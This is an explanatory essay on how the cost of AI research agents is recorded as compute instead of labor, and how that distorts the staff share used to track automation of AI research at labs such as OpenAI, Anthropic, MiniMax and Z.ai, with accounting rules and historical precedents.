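# AI research agents in lab accounts: when labor is recorded as compute spending

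## What the staff share measures and how AI agents fall outside it

The staff share is what an AI company pays its research staff, divided by the sum of that pay and its spending on research compute. Researchers who study AI development hope to use such ratios to learn how much of the work of building AI has passed from people to AI systems. But an AI agent that does a researcher's work draws no salary, and the cost of running it is recorded as compute spending.

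### What a frontier lab buys

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such a lab's research spending goes mostly to staff and computing. The staff are researchers, who propose and test ideas, and engineers, who build the software and keep the systems running. The computing is time on specialized chips in data centers, which the lab owns or rents from a cloud provider. The lab also pays for data, offices and much else, but the staff share excludes these costs.

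Labs split their computing between research and serving customers, using the same kinds of chips for both. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gathers estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. The cost of serving customers does not belong in the staff share.

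An experiment usually means training a model with something changed and measuring whether the result is better. A researcher who suspects that a different order of training data would help can train two small models that differ only in that order and compare their scores. If the new order helps, she repeats the test with larger models, because an improvement in a small model may not carry over to a big one. These larger tests take a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, partly because labs need to check whether algorithms scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the long final runs that produce models for release used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. "Experiment compute" here covers both the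 tests and the final runs.

Inference is running a trained model to produce output. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chips perform inference to answer it. Unlike training, inference doesn't change the model. When a lab uses its own models internally, that inference takes up chip time it could have sold to customers or used for experiments.

Agents increasingly do that in-house work. While a chatbot answers questions, an agent takes on a task of many steps and can use other software, inspect files, run commands and change what it finds, as Johnston, Holtz and colleagues describe it in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. It may work for minutes or hours before returning to the user, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). On an ordinary day, a researcher might ask one agent to write the code for a new test, another to watch a training run for signs of trouble,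 and a third to find out why last night's job crashed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in January 2026 the agents in its research organization mainly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of this work, and notably more technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failing at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference.

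In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, consumed more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days a year, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is a salary in many professions. Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. Emberson describes the total's recent growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. OpenAI and Emberson both value this use at API prices, the rates that outside developers pay. OpenAI's books would show its own cost of running the chips, which may be quite different.

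### The ratio and an example lab

Write *W* for the pay of research staff, *A* for agent inference (the inference a lab runs so that agents can do its research and engineering) and *E* for experiment compute. Research compute is then *A* + *E*, and

staff share = *W* / (*W* + *A* + *E*).

A hypothetical lab spends $300 million a year on research staff and $700 million on research compute. Its staff share is 300 / (300 + 700), or 30 percent. These figures are not unrealistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. Later sections vary the figures to show how the staff share changes.

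The staff share causes a good deal of confusion because it can fall while a lab is hiring and because it changes with the price of compute. Consider a lab that spends $300 million on pay and $700 million on research compute, for a staff share of 30 percent. If pay rises to $330 million and compute to $1 billion, the share drops to just under 25 percent, although the lab spends a tenth more on people. If instead the price of chip time falls by a fifth, the lab could run the same experiments for $560 million, and its staff share would rise to about 35 percent with nobody hired and no task reassigned.

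The staff share also depends on who is counted. In its September figures, OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A lab that counted only scientists would report a smaller *W* and a lower staff share for the same work.

### One repair, two entries

Suppose a training script crashes after three hours. An engineer reads the error log, guesses that the script is running out of memory, and reproduces the crash on a few chips to check. She finds that the script keeps old data it no longer needs, changes a few lines and restarts the run. The lab has paid for most of a day of her time, which counts toward *W*, and a little chip time to reproduce the crash, which counts toward *E*.

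Suppose an agent makes the same repair. It reads the same log, repeats the crash on the same chips, finds the same fault and changes the same lines. The chip time for the test is still part of *E*, but the lab now pays for the reading, guessing and rewriting as inference, in *A*, instead of as salary. *A* is on the compute side of the ratio, so if the labor costs $1,000 either way, $1,000 moves from pay to compute. Total spending is the same and the script works equally well, but the staff share is a little lower.

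In a real lab, the engineer usually stays on the payroll and moves to other work. *W* then stays the same, *A* is added to the compute bill, and the share still falls. OpenAI describes a similar case. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance declined in 2026 as agents became good at troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions to spend the time on other improvements. Nobody in that account lost a salary, and the company got troubleshooting from agents and some additional engineering from people, so the amount of research labor went up. A reader who saw only the spending totals would see a larger compute bill and an unchanged payroll, and might well conclude that labor had come to matter less.

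One remedy is to count the agents as labor. The agent-inclusive labor share moves agent inference to the other side:

agent-inclusive labor share = (*W* + *A*) / (*W* + *A* + *E*).

The $1,000 repair does not change this ratio, because the money only moves from *W* to *A*. The table shows how each kind of cost counts in the two ratios.

| What the lab pays for | In the staff share | In the agent-inclusive labor share |
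|---|---|---|
| An engineer's day of debugging | Labor | Labor |
| Inference for an agent that debugs | Compute | Labor |
| Chip time to rerun the script | Compute | Compute |
| Inference that serves customers | Left out | Left out |

Outsiders cannot calculate the agent-inclusive share, because it requires *A*. Cunningham and colleagues' survey of the evidence on AI research spending lists "No data available" for the share that goes to inference. *Four views of AI automation*, an essay on labs that automate themselves, likewise reports no public studies at the level of the lab, where managers divide compute among customers, internal inference and training. Accounting rules separately determine the line on which each cost appears in the published accounts.

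### Why anyone watches the ratio

If AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems, progress might speed up, possibly a great deal. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found no consensus among specialists on whether progress would accelerate or level off. It warned that new data might not settle the matter, because people with different assumptions can interpret the same data differently. It still judged that better indicators would be valuable, because existing evidence, including benchmark tests, is insufficient.

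Cunningham and colleagues estimate the growth of a lab's research effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. For the example lab, if staff time grew by 10 percent and research compute by 50 percent, effort would grow by roughly 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 50, or 38 percent. (The formula is exact only for small changes.) They then compare the growth of effort with the growth of algorithmic efficiency, meaning the fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, to estimate how much progress a lab gets from its effort. In their tentative calibration, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-unit gain in model capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the figure since the launch of coding agents at about 9 percent, and think it has been rising lately. The data they most want from labs include the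 split of research spending among people, data, experiments and inference.

The most direct proposal to track such a ratio came in March 2026 from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization known as GovAI. There Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, set out fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. Metric 13 is the capital share of AI R&D spending, which they define as

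capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D expenditure × 100,

where the total includes labor, compute and other costs. This is nearly the staff share upside down. If a lab had no other costs, the two would add up to 100 percent, and the example lab would have a capital share of 70. Give it $100 million of other research costs, such as data, and its capital share falls to about 64 percent while its staff share stays at 30. A lab that went on a spree of buying data could therefore lower its capital share without any change in the balance between people and computing.

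Chan and colleagues expect spending on compute to grow relative to spending on labor and everything else as AI systems take over work that people did. Because the cost of an agent counts as capital, automation raises the capital share, which makes the metric useful for detecting automation. But the same classification makes the staff share, the salary side of the ratio, misleading as a measure of how much research labor the lab uses.

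They rate the metric's feasibility as high. Companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of R&D could help with comparisons between companies. They call separating compute from labor "straightforward accounting". That seems right for invoices and payslips, but it doesn't separate an agent's inference from an experiment, because both appear on the compute bill. In a footnote, they mention a broader variant, the network-adjusted capital share, which would also account for human labor further up the supply chain. For example, part of what a lab pays for a chip becomes wages at the companies that designed and made it.

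The entry lists one limitation, under the label "Ambiguity". A rising capital share could reflect automation, but it could equally reflect larger investments in training runs, changes in the price of compute, or waste. Chan and colleagues later describe weaknesses that many of their metrics share. Many are lagging indicators, which register automation only after it has happened. Companies would collect most of the numbers themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention, so independent third parties should help corroborate the numbers. Progress also may not rise in step with the metrics. A lab could automate nearly everything and still be held up by one task that only people can do, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

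They want companies to track the capital share, which they count among the relatively straightforward measures of how far automation has gone, along with the number of researchers and how compute is divided among uses. They also want governments to develop systems for confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide totals, and name the capital share as a promising candidate for such reporting. They rate it as only moderately sensitive because it would reveal the basic structure of a lab's spending but none of its techniques. For measures that third parties could estimate from public sources, they suggest compute use and headcount but do not mention the capital share.

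Of the rival explanations under "Ambiguity", larger training runs are the hardest to rule out. Suppose the example lab's staff share falls next year from 30 to 20 percent, with pay still at $300 million and research compute up from $700 million to $1.2 billion. The extra $500 million may have bought agents that now write most of the code and watch most of the runs. Or it may have bought bigger experiments, which the same people designed and supervised as before. The staff share is 20 percent in both cases, so it can't distinguish automation from larger experiments on its own. Labs can also do both at once. At OpenAI, the total running time of research agents was below the total of human working time before June 2026, and by mid-August it was 3.1 times as large. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025,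 and OpenAI noted that its available compute had grown significantly. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with a breakdown of compute use, which few people outside a lab will have.

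## How accounting rules classify work done by agents

Neither US nor international accounting standards require a company to report what its AI agents cost. In the United States, the main rule on research spending is ASC 730, whose guidance on research costs dates from 1974. KPMG's *Research and development* (2025), a handbook for accountants, reproduces much of the standard's text. A company must record research and development costs as expenses when it incurs them, which reduces that year's profit. The standard sorts these costs into five groups: materials, equipment and facilities; personnel; intangible assets purchased from others; contract services; and indirect costs.

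Personnel costs are the salaries, wages and related costs of people engaged in research. A lab therefore records an agent's cost in one of the other cost groups, depending on how it obtained the chips and the model.

### One agent, three routes into the books

If the lab whose agent repaired a crashed training script rents its chips from a cloud provider, it is paying another company for a service connected with its research. The cost fits under contract services and becomes research and development expense when the agent does the work. The provider's invoice typically lists the type of machine, the hours and the price. A reader could learn from it that the lab rented 64 chips for a day, but not whether they ran an agent or trained a small model. Labs can attach project labels to the machines they rent, and these may appear on the bill, but a label like "research-3" gives little information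 about the work.

A lab that owns its chips receives no invoice for the agent's work. It was billed when it bought the machines, perhaps two years earlier. Because the machines have what ASC 730 calls alternative future uses, such as other research projects or serving customers, the lab records them as an asset and spreads their price over the years it expects to use them. Each year's portion is depreciation, which KPMG confirms is a research cost when the equipment is used in research. A server that costs $300,000 and lasts five years adds $60,000 a year, or just under $7 an hour. The electricity bill covers the whole building, so the lab also has to estimate how much power the agent used.

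Depreciation depends on how long the lab expects its servers to last. If it raises its estimate from five years to six, the annual charge per server falls to $50,000. The staff share of its recorded costs then rises, even though the same people and agents do the same work.

A lab can also pay per request to use another company's model. This is a contract service too, but the bill usually lists the model and the amount of text it processed, which shows that the spending was on inference. The bill doesn't show the task, so the same account might pay for an agent that repairs scripts and for an experiment that compares rival models.

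Under the US rules, a lab that trains its own model has usually expensed the training before the agent starts work, so the agent's later cost is mostly chip time and power. An outside seller charges for chip time and normally tries to recover some of its training costs and make a profit. A lab that buys its model can therefore record a higher cost for the same repair, which is one reason the choice of price for agent work matters.

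| How the lab runs the agent | Likely group under ASC 730 | What the invoice identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud chips | Contract services | Machines and hours, but not their use |
| Its own chips | Depreciation of equipment, plus a share of power | Nothing about the agent's work |
| Another company's model | Contract services | The model and the amount of inference, but not the task |

In all three cases, the cost is recorded as research expense only if the work counts as research. ASC 730 includes the development of tools that facilitate research. It excludes troubleshooting during commercial production and routine efforts to improve an existing product. An agent that repairs a training script is doing research and development. If it spends the next hour repairing the system that answers customers, the cost of that hour probably belongs in cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing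 what the company sells. The agent uses the same model and chips in both hours, so the lab can classify the costs correctly only if it records the purpose of each job.

Many companies outside the United States follow international standards instead. Under IAS 38, the standard on intangible assets, they expense research but record development spending as an asset once a project meets certain conditions, including technical feasibility and probable economic benefits. They then charge the cost to later years through amortization, which works like depreciation, so some of the cost of an agent's work in 2026 could become an expense in 2029. IAS 38 also lists employee benefits separately from materials and services as components of such an asset's cost, so a researcher's work and an agent's work on the same asset are recorded under different components.

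### Expenses by function and by nature

A company can group its expenses by function, meaning what the spending was for, such as research, sales or cost of revenue. Or it can group them by nature, meaning what the company bought, with categories such as pay, depreciation and electricity.

If the example lab reports by function, its income statement shows research and development as a single $1 billion line, and a reader can't tell that $300 million of it is pay. If it reports by nature, the pay line also includes pay for salespeople and lawyers, and the computing costs include the chips that serve customers. Calculating the staff share requires classifying costs both ways at once, because *W* is the pay within the research line.

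US companies with publicly traded securities will soon have to provide something close to this. In November 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, issued ASU 2024-03. According to Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses*, the income statement stays as it is, but a table in the footnotes must break down each relevant expense line into five categories: purchases of inventory, employee compensation, depreciation, amortization of intangible assets, and depletion of oil, gas and other resources. Companies may use estimates that reasonably approximate the amounts.

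The standard applies to annual periods beginning after December 15, 2026, and to interim periods within fiscal years beginning after December 15, 2027. A company that uses the calendar year must therefore include the table in its 2027 annual report, which will appear in early 2028, and in its quarterly reports from 2028 on. Companies may adopt the standard earlier. Private companies are generally exempt unless they are going public.

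Suppose the example lab falls under the standard. Of its $700 million in research compute, $250 million is depreciation on its own machines and $450 million is cloud rent. The footnote would show employee compensation of $300 million, depreciation of $250 million and other costs of $450 million. If the lab has no other research costs, this is an improvement because a reader can calculate the staff share of 30 percent directly.

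These categories still do not show how much was spent on agents. If agents used $100 million of the compute, $40 million on owned machines and $60 million on rented ones, the $40 million would be included in depreciation and the $60 million in "other". According to the accounting firm RSM, a company only has to describe in words the amounts that the table does not break out. A lab could add a line for agent inference, but the standard does not require it. The categories also depend on the contract. Deloitte notes that the cost of an asset held under a finance lease, which resembles a purchase, belongs with depreciation or amortization. If the lab replaced some of its cloud rental with such a lease, part of the agents' cost would move from "other" to depreciation even though their work had not changed.

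Even human labor can be classified as "other". When a company pays a contract manufacturer to assemble its product, Deloitte considers it reasonable to list the materials as inventory and the assembly as "other". The workers who assemble the product earn wages, but from the manufacturer. Employee compensation in the new table will therefore cover only what a company pays its own employees, which can be quite different from the amount of human work behind its products.

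### Dividing the cost of a shared cluster

Labs rarely buy chips for agents alone. A single cluster, a large group of connected machines, may process customers' queries in the afternoon and run agents and experiments overnight. The lab has to divide the cluster's rent or depreciation among these uses. For shared costs, ASC 730 requires only that research include "a reasonable allocation of indirect costs", without giving a formula.

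An obvious way to divide the cost is by chip-hours, so that an activity that used a tenth of them bears a tenth of the cost. But some chips always stand idle, because labs keep a reserve for surges in demand and jobs crash or finish early. Someone has to decide which activity is charged for the idle hours.

Suppose a lab spends $300 million on research staff and $1 billion on a cluster. Customers use 40 percent of the chip-hours, experiments use 30 percent, agents use 10 percent, and 20 percent are idle. The table shows the two ratios under different rules.

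| Who pays for the idle hours | Research compute | Staff share | Agent-inclusive labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | $400 million | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| All three uses, in proportion | $500 million | 37.5% | 53.1% |
| Experiments | $600 million | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Agents | $600 million | 33.3% | 66.7% |

A lab could defend any of these choices. It may hold the reserve for customers, or researchers may have booked machines and then left them idle while waiting for a bug fix. It may also argue that the reserve exists so that agents can start at any moment. Depending on the choice, the staff share varies by almost 10 percentage points and the agent-inclusive share by 22, even though the people, agents and experiments are the same. A lab that wants to show investors a healthy profit on each sale has a reason to charge idle chips to research, because that lowers its cost of revenue.

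The time of day when agents run can also affect their recorded cost. If agents run only at night, on machines the lab needs for customers by day, dividing the machines' cost by chip-hours assigns the agents a substantial share. An accountant who reasons that the lab would own the machines anyway might charge the agents for little more than electricity. If the lab switches from the first method to the second, its reported spending on agents will drop sharply. Before comparing two years, a reader needs to know whether the allocation rule changed between them.

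### Temporary workers in American factories

Statisticians faced a similar problem with human workers in the 1990s, when American manufacturers increasingly filled jobs through staffing agencies. Agency workers typically worked beside the factory's own employees and under its managers, but the agency was their legal employer, so official statistics counted them in the employment services industry. Manufacturing productivity statistics treated their work as a purchased business service, much as a lab's books treat a rented agent's work.

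No survey recorded how many of these workers were in factories each year. Dey, Houseman and Polivka (2006), in *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Employment Services*, estimated the number for 1989 to 2004. From a large survey of employers they calculated how many staffing workers there were in each of 18 occupations. They then multiplied each count by the probability that a worker in that occupation had a factory assignment:

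factory staffing workers = sum over occupations of (probability of a factory assignment × staffing workers in the occupation).

The probabilities came from five rounds of a household survey that asked temporary workers where their agency had sent them. They were 85.5 percent for production workers, 49.9 percent for laborers and helpers, and 19.3 percent for office staff.

By this method, the number of staffing workers in factories grew from about 419,000 in 1989 to over 1.4 million in 2000. Official manufacturing employment fell by 4.1 percent over those years, but with the staffing workers included, it rose by 1.4 percent. The official figures accurately counted the people on manufacturers' payrolls, but they showed a decline while the number of people doing factory work grew. Including the staffing workers did not eliminate the much steeper losses after 2000.

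The same classification distorted measured productivity, or output per worker. When a factory replaced an employee with an agency worker, its output stayed the same but its official workforce shrank, so productivity appeared to rise. Dey and colleagues estimate that this added half a percentage point a year to measured productivity growth from 1989 to 2000, about 14 percent of the total. The effect reversed in the 2001 downturn. Factories let agency workers go first, and because the statistics omitted those cuts, measured productivity growth was 1.2 percentage points too low.

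These estimates assume that the probability of a factory assignment within each occupation stayed constant. Tests on the three main occupations largely supported this assumption for 1995 to 2005. Agency workers also worked about 8 percent fewer hours a week than comparable factory employees, but adjusting for that hardly changed the productivity result. The published version of the study, *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services* (2012), found that staffing workers added 9.2 percent to manufacturing employment in 2006, up from 2.3 percent in 1989. A later update, *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Temporary Help Services* (2017), put temporary workers alone at 9.7 percent of direct employees in 2015. That figure is less certain because the household survey had not run since 2005, so it assumes that the old pattern still held.

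Multifactor productivity, a broader official statistic, probably didn't avoid the error, even though it counts purchased services as an input. The tables behind it assigned about 15 percent of staffing services to manufacturing in 1992 and 5 percent in 1997, while Dey and colleagues estimated that 29 and 36 percent of staffing workers were in manufacturing in those years. The agent-inclusive labor share classifies agents correctly, but it will also be badly wrong if a lab's estimate of *A* is several times too high or too low.

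The comparison with agency workers is imperfect because agents earn no wages. When a lab hires workers through an agency, their wages are labor income even though the agency pays them. A lab's spending on agents doesn't pass through to a worker in this way.

### Intellectual property and the US labor share

A second precedent concerns the much-studied decline in the US labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2019) argues that the decline came from a change in accounting.

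Until 1999, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, treated a company's spending on software as a running cost, like electricity. It then reclassified software as investment, and in 2013 it did the same for research and development and for artistic originals, which include entertainment and literary works. It also revised the figures for earlier years.

Under the new treatment, software that a company writes for itself counts as an asset, so the measured value of the company's output rises. National accounts have to balance, so income must rise by the same amount, and the bureau assigns all the extra income to capital. Workers' recorded pay stays the same while total income grows, so the labor share falls.

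In 2017, employees in private industry received $8,478 billion. Counting intellectual property as investment raised value added, the income that the industries generated, from $16,203 billion to $17,032 billion, which lowered employees' share of it from 52.3 to 49.8 percent. In 1947, when companies invested far less in software and research, the same change lowered the share by only about half a percentage point. Growth in such investment can therefore make the share fall over time even if it would have stayed flat under the old measure.

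For the whole economy, Koh and colleagues calculate that the labor share fell from 54.2 percent in 1947 to 51.0 percent in 2017 under the current rules. When they undid the reclassification by subtracting the added amounts from both capital income and total income, the labor share had no trend and averaged 54.2 percent. In the version published in *Econometrica*, Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) extended the period to 90 years and again found that the accounting change explained the entire decline.

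Barkai, Nallareddy and Ogneva (2025) dispute this in *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline*. They use the same national data and find a clear fall in the labor share in recent decades under either accounting treatment. They object to fitting one straight line through about 90 years, because it mixes a slow rise in intellectual property investment with a recent fall in the labor share. They also find that depreciation offsets nearly all of the increase in the investment rate, so the labor share of income after depreciation hardly depends on the accounting treatment. The accounting change may therefore explain much less of the recent decline than Koh and colleagues believe. But it does lower the labor share of income before depreciation, because it adds to total income without changing pay.

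The staff share also falls when a lab keeps its engineers and adds agents. But the lab has spent more and received more work, while the national revision changed only how statisticians recorded past spending.

Koh and colleagues also question attributing all income from intellectual property to capital. Research workers often take part of their pay in stock or options, and the bureau leaves much of this out of employee compensation, so some of what the accounts call capital income is payment for work. Koh and colleagues cite a report that founders and employees own an average of 52 percent of startups in their early funding rounds.

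### Whether agents are capital

An economist might argue that the accounts need no correction. A lab owns or rents its agents and pays them nothing. It can copy them, switch them off or sell their time to customers. By the usual tests they are capital, like factory machines. When machines replace workers, the share of spending that goes to wages ought to fall, and a ratio that counted the machines as labor would hide that change.

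In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) define AI as a form of capital made up of software, data and computing, which fits into the existing categories of national accounts. When an ordinary company pays to use a model in its production, they interpret the fee as rent for capital that the provider owns. They also discuss companies that produce AI, where AI capital can replace labor in making more AI. One of their main indicators of AI's spread compares the income of AI capital with the income of labor. If they counted agents as labor, this indicator could no longer detect agents replacing people.

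Bontadini and colleagues criticize the national accounts for a different reason. The accounts record investment by the company that owns the machines, so a firm that uses a lot of AI through the cloud can appear to have little capital. For companies that develop AI, Bontadini and colleagues accept the usual treatment of AI cloud services as a purchased input. They also explain that under the 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts, a long contract for dedicated cloud hardware can count as investment by the user if the user bears the operating risk, but ordinary pay-per-use access to a model doesn't. The same agent could thus be capital under one contract and a purchased service under another, but it wouldn't be labor under either.

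When an agent repairs a script, the money goes to chip makers, power companies, cloud providers or the model's developer, not to the lab's research staff. Agent inference therefore belongs under compute in any account of how a lab divides its spending between employees and suppliers.

The accounts show whom a lab paid, but not how much work was done. If a factory replaces a hundred employees with a hundred agency workers, its accounts correctly record less pay and more purchased services, but it still needs the same amount of assembly work. Likewise, a lab that moves its debugging from engineers to agents still needs the same debugging. An estimate of the effort that goes into AI research should include this work regardless of who is paid for it, which is why the agent-inclusive share should be calculated alongside the staff share.

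The best reason to call the agents' work labor is that an agent can take on an assignment in much the same form as a junior engineer. A manager can describe a bug to either one, and either may come back with a repair or a question. Where the two are interchangeable, a measure that counts only the engineer will miss part of the work. One objection is that an excavator does the work of many people with shovels, and nobody counts its fuel as labor. But an excavator takes over only the digging, and someone still has to operate it and decide where to dig.

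This answer doesn't give a sharp boundary. Labs have long used software that automatically tries out many training settings, which researchers once did by hand, and they have always counted the cost of running it as compute. If a lab now counted agents as labor but left the older software under compute, part of the apparent growth in research labor would come from where it drew the line. The lab could avoid much of the argument by publishing *W*, *A* and *E* separately and describing what *A* includes. Readers could then calculate whichever ratio they need, depending on whether they regard agents as capital or are interested in the amount of research work.

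## What AI companies' published accounts reveal

The most useful accounts for calculating a staff share come from MiniMax and Z.ai, two small Chinese companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Both sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to publish detailed financial records. Anthropic published a filing in the United States in October 2026. Its figures are newer and far larger, but they don't separate research compute from the cost of serving customers. OpenAI has not published its accounts, though some figures for 2025 have leaked.

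### MiniMax and Z.ai

Epoch AI took the figures from the two prospectuses and sorted each company's operating expenses into four groups. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |

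If the staff row is *W* and the R&D compute row is *A* + *E*, MiniMax's staff share is 48 / (48 + 142), or 25 percent, and Z.ai's is 72 / (72 + 183), or 28 percent. Both are close to the example lab's 30 percent.

The true shares are probably lower. The four groups add up to all of a company's operating expenses, so the staff group appears to cover everyone on the payroll, including salespeople and lawyers, while *W* should cover only research staff. If research staff earned three quarters of the pay, the shares would be 20 percent for MiniMax and 23 percent for Z.ai, or 14 and 16 percent if they earned half. The staff figures also include stock-based pay, which costs a company no cash.

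Z.ai's compute figure is also incomplete. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that MiniMax rents all its research computing, while Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment. Z.ai's prospectus doesn't give the cost of its own research hardware, so the $183 million covers only fees to outside providers. Denain and Wu think Z.ai relies mainly on those providers. If its own machines added $20 million, Z.ai's share would drop from 28 to 26 percent.

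MiniMax's figure is also in some doubt. Denain and Wu, in an analysis published with Epoch AI, put the company's R&D compute at $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025. The table gives slightly more than that for just the last nine of those months, so one of the two periods is probably wrong. If $141 million covers the full year, nine months would come to about $106 million, and the share would be 31 percent instead of 25.

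The inference compute row shows the $38 million cost of running models for customers. An agent that repairs a training script at MiniMax also uses inference, but that cost presumably belongs to the $142 million of R&D compute. Treating the $38 million as spending on agent inference would therefore give a meaningless agent-inclusive labor share of 38 percent.

R&D compute covers several kinds of work. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 23 percent of it at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, with wide margins of error. AI companies use the rest for experiments, models they never release, and synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes. Producing synthetic data is inference, but it doesn't usually replace a researcher's work. So even if MiniMax divided its R&D compute into training and inference, the inference part would not equal *A*.

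The figures therefore put only very loose limits on MiniMax's agent-inclusive share. If the company used no agents, the share would be 25 percent, the same as the staff share. If agents used all of the roughly $110 million of compute spent outside the final training runs, it would be (48 + 110) / 190, or 83 percent. The true share is probably much nearer 25 percent, since a company has to spend compute on experiments to develop a model, but that judgment is based on how labs work, not on the prospectus.

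### Anthropic's compute and infrastructure line

In the United States, a company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it can sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on October 26, and this first version includes financial statements through June. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense, the company's main cost, was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025.

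A week later, Anthropic filed an amendment with its third-quarter results. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion from July to September, more than in the whole first half of the year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares that quarter with all of 2023, when Anthropic spent $433 million on compute.

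Compute and infrastructure is an expense by nature, so the line doesn't reveal what the computing was for. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes the line as the data center capacity that runs Anthropic's models, which might suggest that it covers only customers. Sacra notes that it includes spending beyond serving customers and warns against calculating a gross margin from it. (Gross margin is the fraction of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product.)

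The size of the line supports Sacra's reading. The filing implies a 2025 total of about $7.4 billion. Sacra gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months. Fourth-quarter revenue was $2.04 billion, which by Tully's account covered between 67 and 69 percent of compute costs, implying about another $3 billion. Before the filing, Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, or $6.8 billion together. If those estimates are roughly right, $7.4 billion is far too large for either alone but fits the two combined. Agents that work on Anthropic's own code use the same models and probably the same data centers, so their cost is presumably in the line too.

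Denain and Wu wrote in March 2026 that stock market filings had been their best source on compute spending, and they hoped to learn more when the large American companies went public. Anthropic's accounts give less detail than those of MiniMax and Z.ai on how compute spending is split between research and serving customers. Anthropic has published some information elsewhere on how it allocates compute, which is covered in the discussion of compute records.

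The accounts do include pay. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that company-wide personnel costs were $1.711 billion in the third quarter, $1.857 billion in the second, and $489 million in the third quarter of 2025. Stock-based pay made up $1.1 billion of the latest quarter's total.

Anthropic has so far bought nearly all its computing from other companies. Tully was surprised to find that its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, about a twentieth of the compute line. Anthropic now plans to buy or lease some of its own chips and place them in data centers that others operate. In one arrangement, Dina reports, banks and investors will fund a new company that buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. If the accountants treat this as a finance lease, part of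 each payment will count as interest, which is not an operating expense. The compute line could then grow more slowly than Anthropic's use of computing, and anyone comparing 2026 with 2028 would need to correct for this.

### Compute as a share of Anthropic's expenses

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating expenses were $16.979 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up 53 percent of those expenses.

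Revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.163 billion, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the operating loss as $2.1 billion. Expenses were therefore about $3.26 billion, and compute made up 72 percent of them. Because Parekh rounds the loss, compute's true share could be anywhere from 70 to 73 percent.

The method's estimates for later quarters match reported expenses. It gives $10.58 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $17.52 billion for the third, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $10.6 billion and $17.5 billion. The method works only with the operating loss. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, mostly because its rising valuation increased the recorded value of notes that convert into shares, so adding the net loss to revenue would make compute look like 9 percent of costs.

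Compute fell by about 19 percentage points as a share of expenses while Anthropic was giving more work to agents. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company merges more than 80 percent of its production code through Claude, its own model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the use of AI to improve AI as the core of the company's business plan. The November amendment added a warning, quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Chan and colleagues expect automation to raise compute's share of research spending, so the fall might seem to count against either their prediction or Anthropic's account of its own progress.

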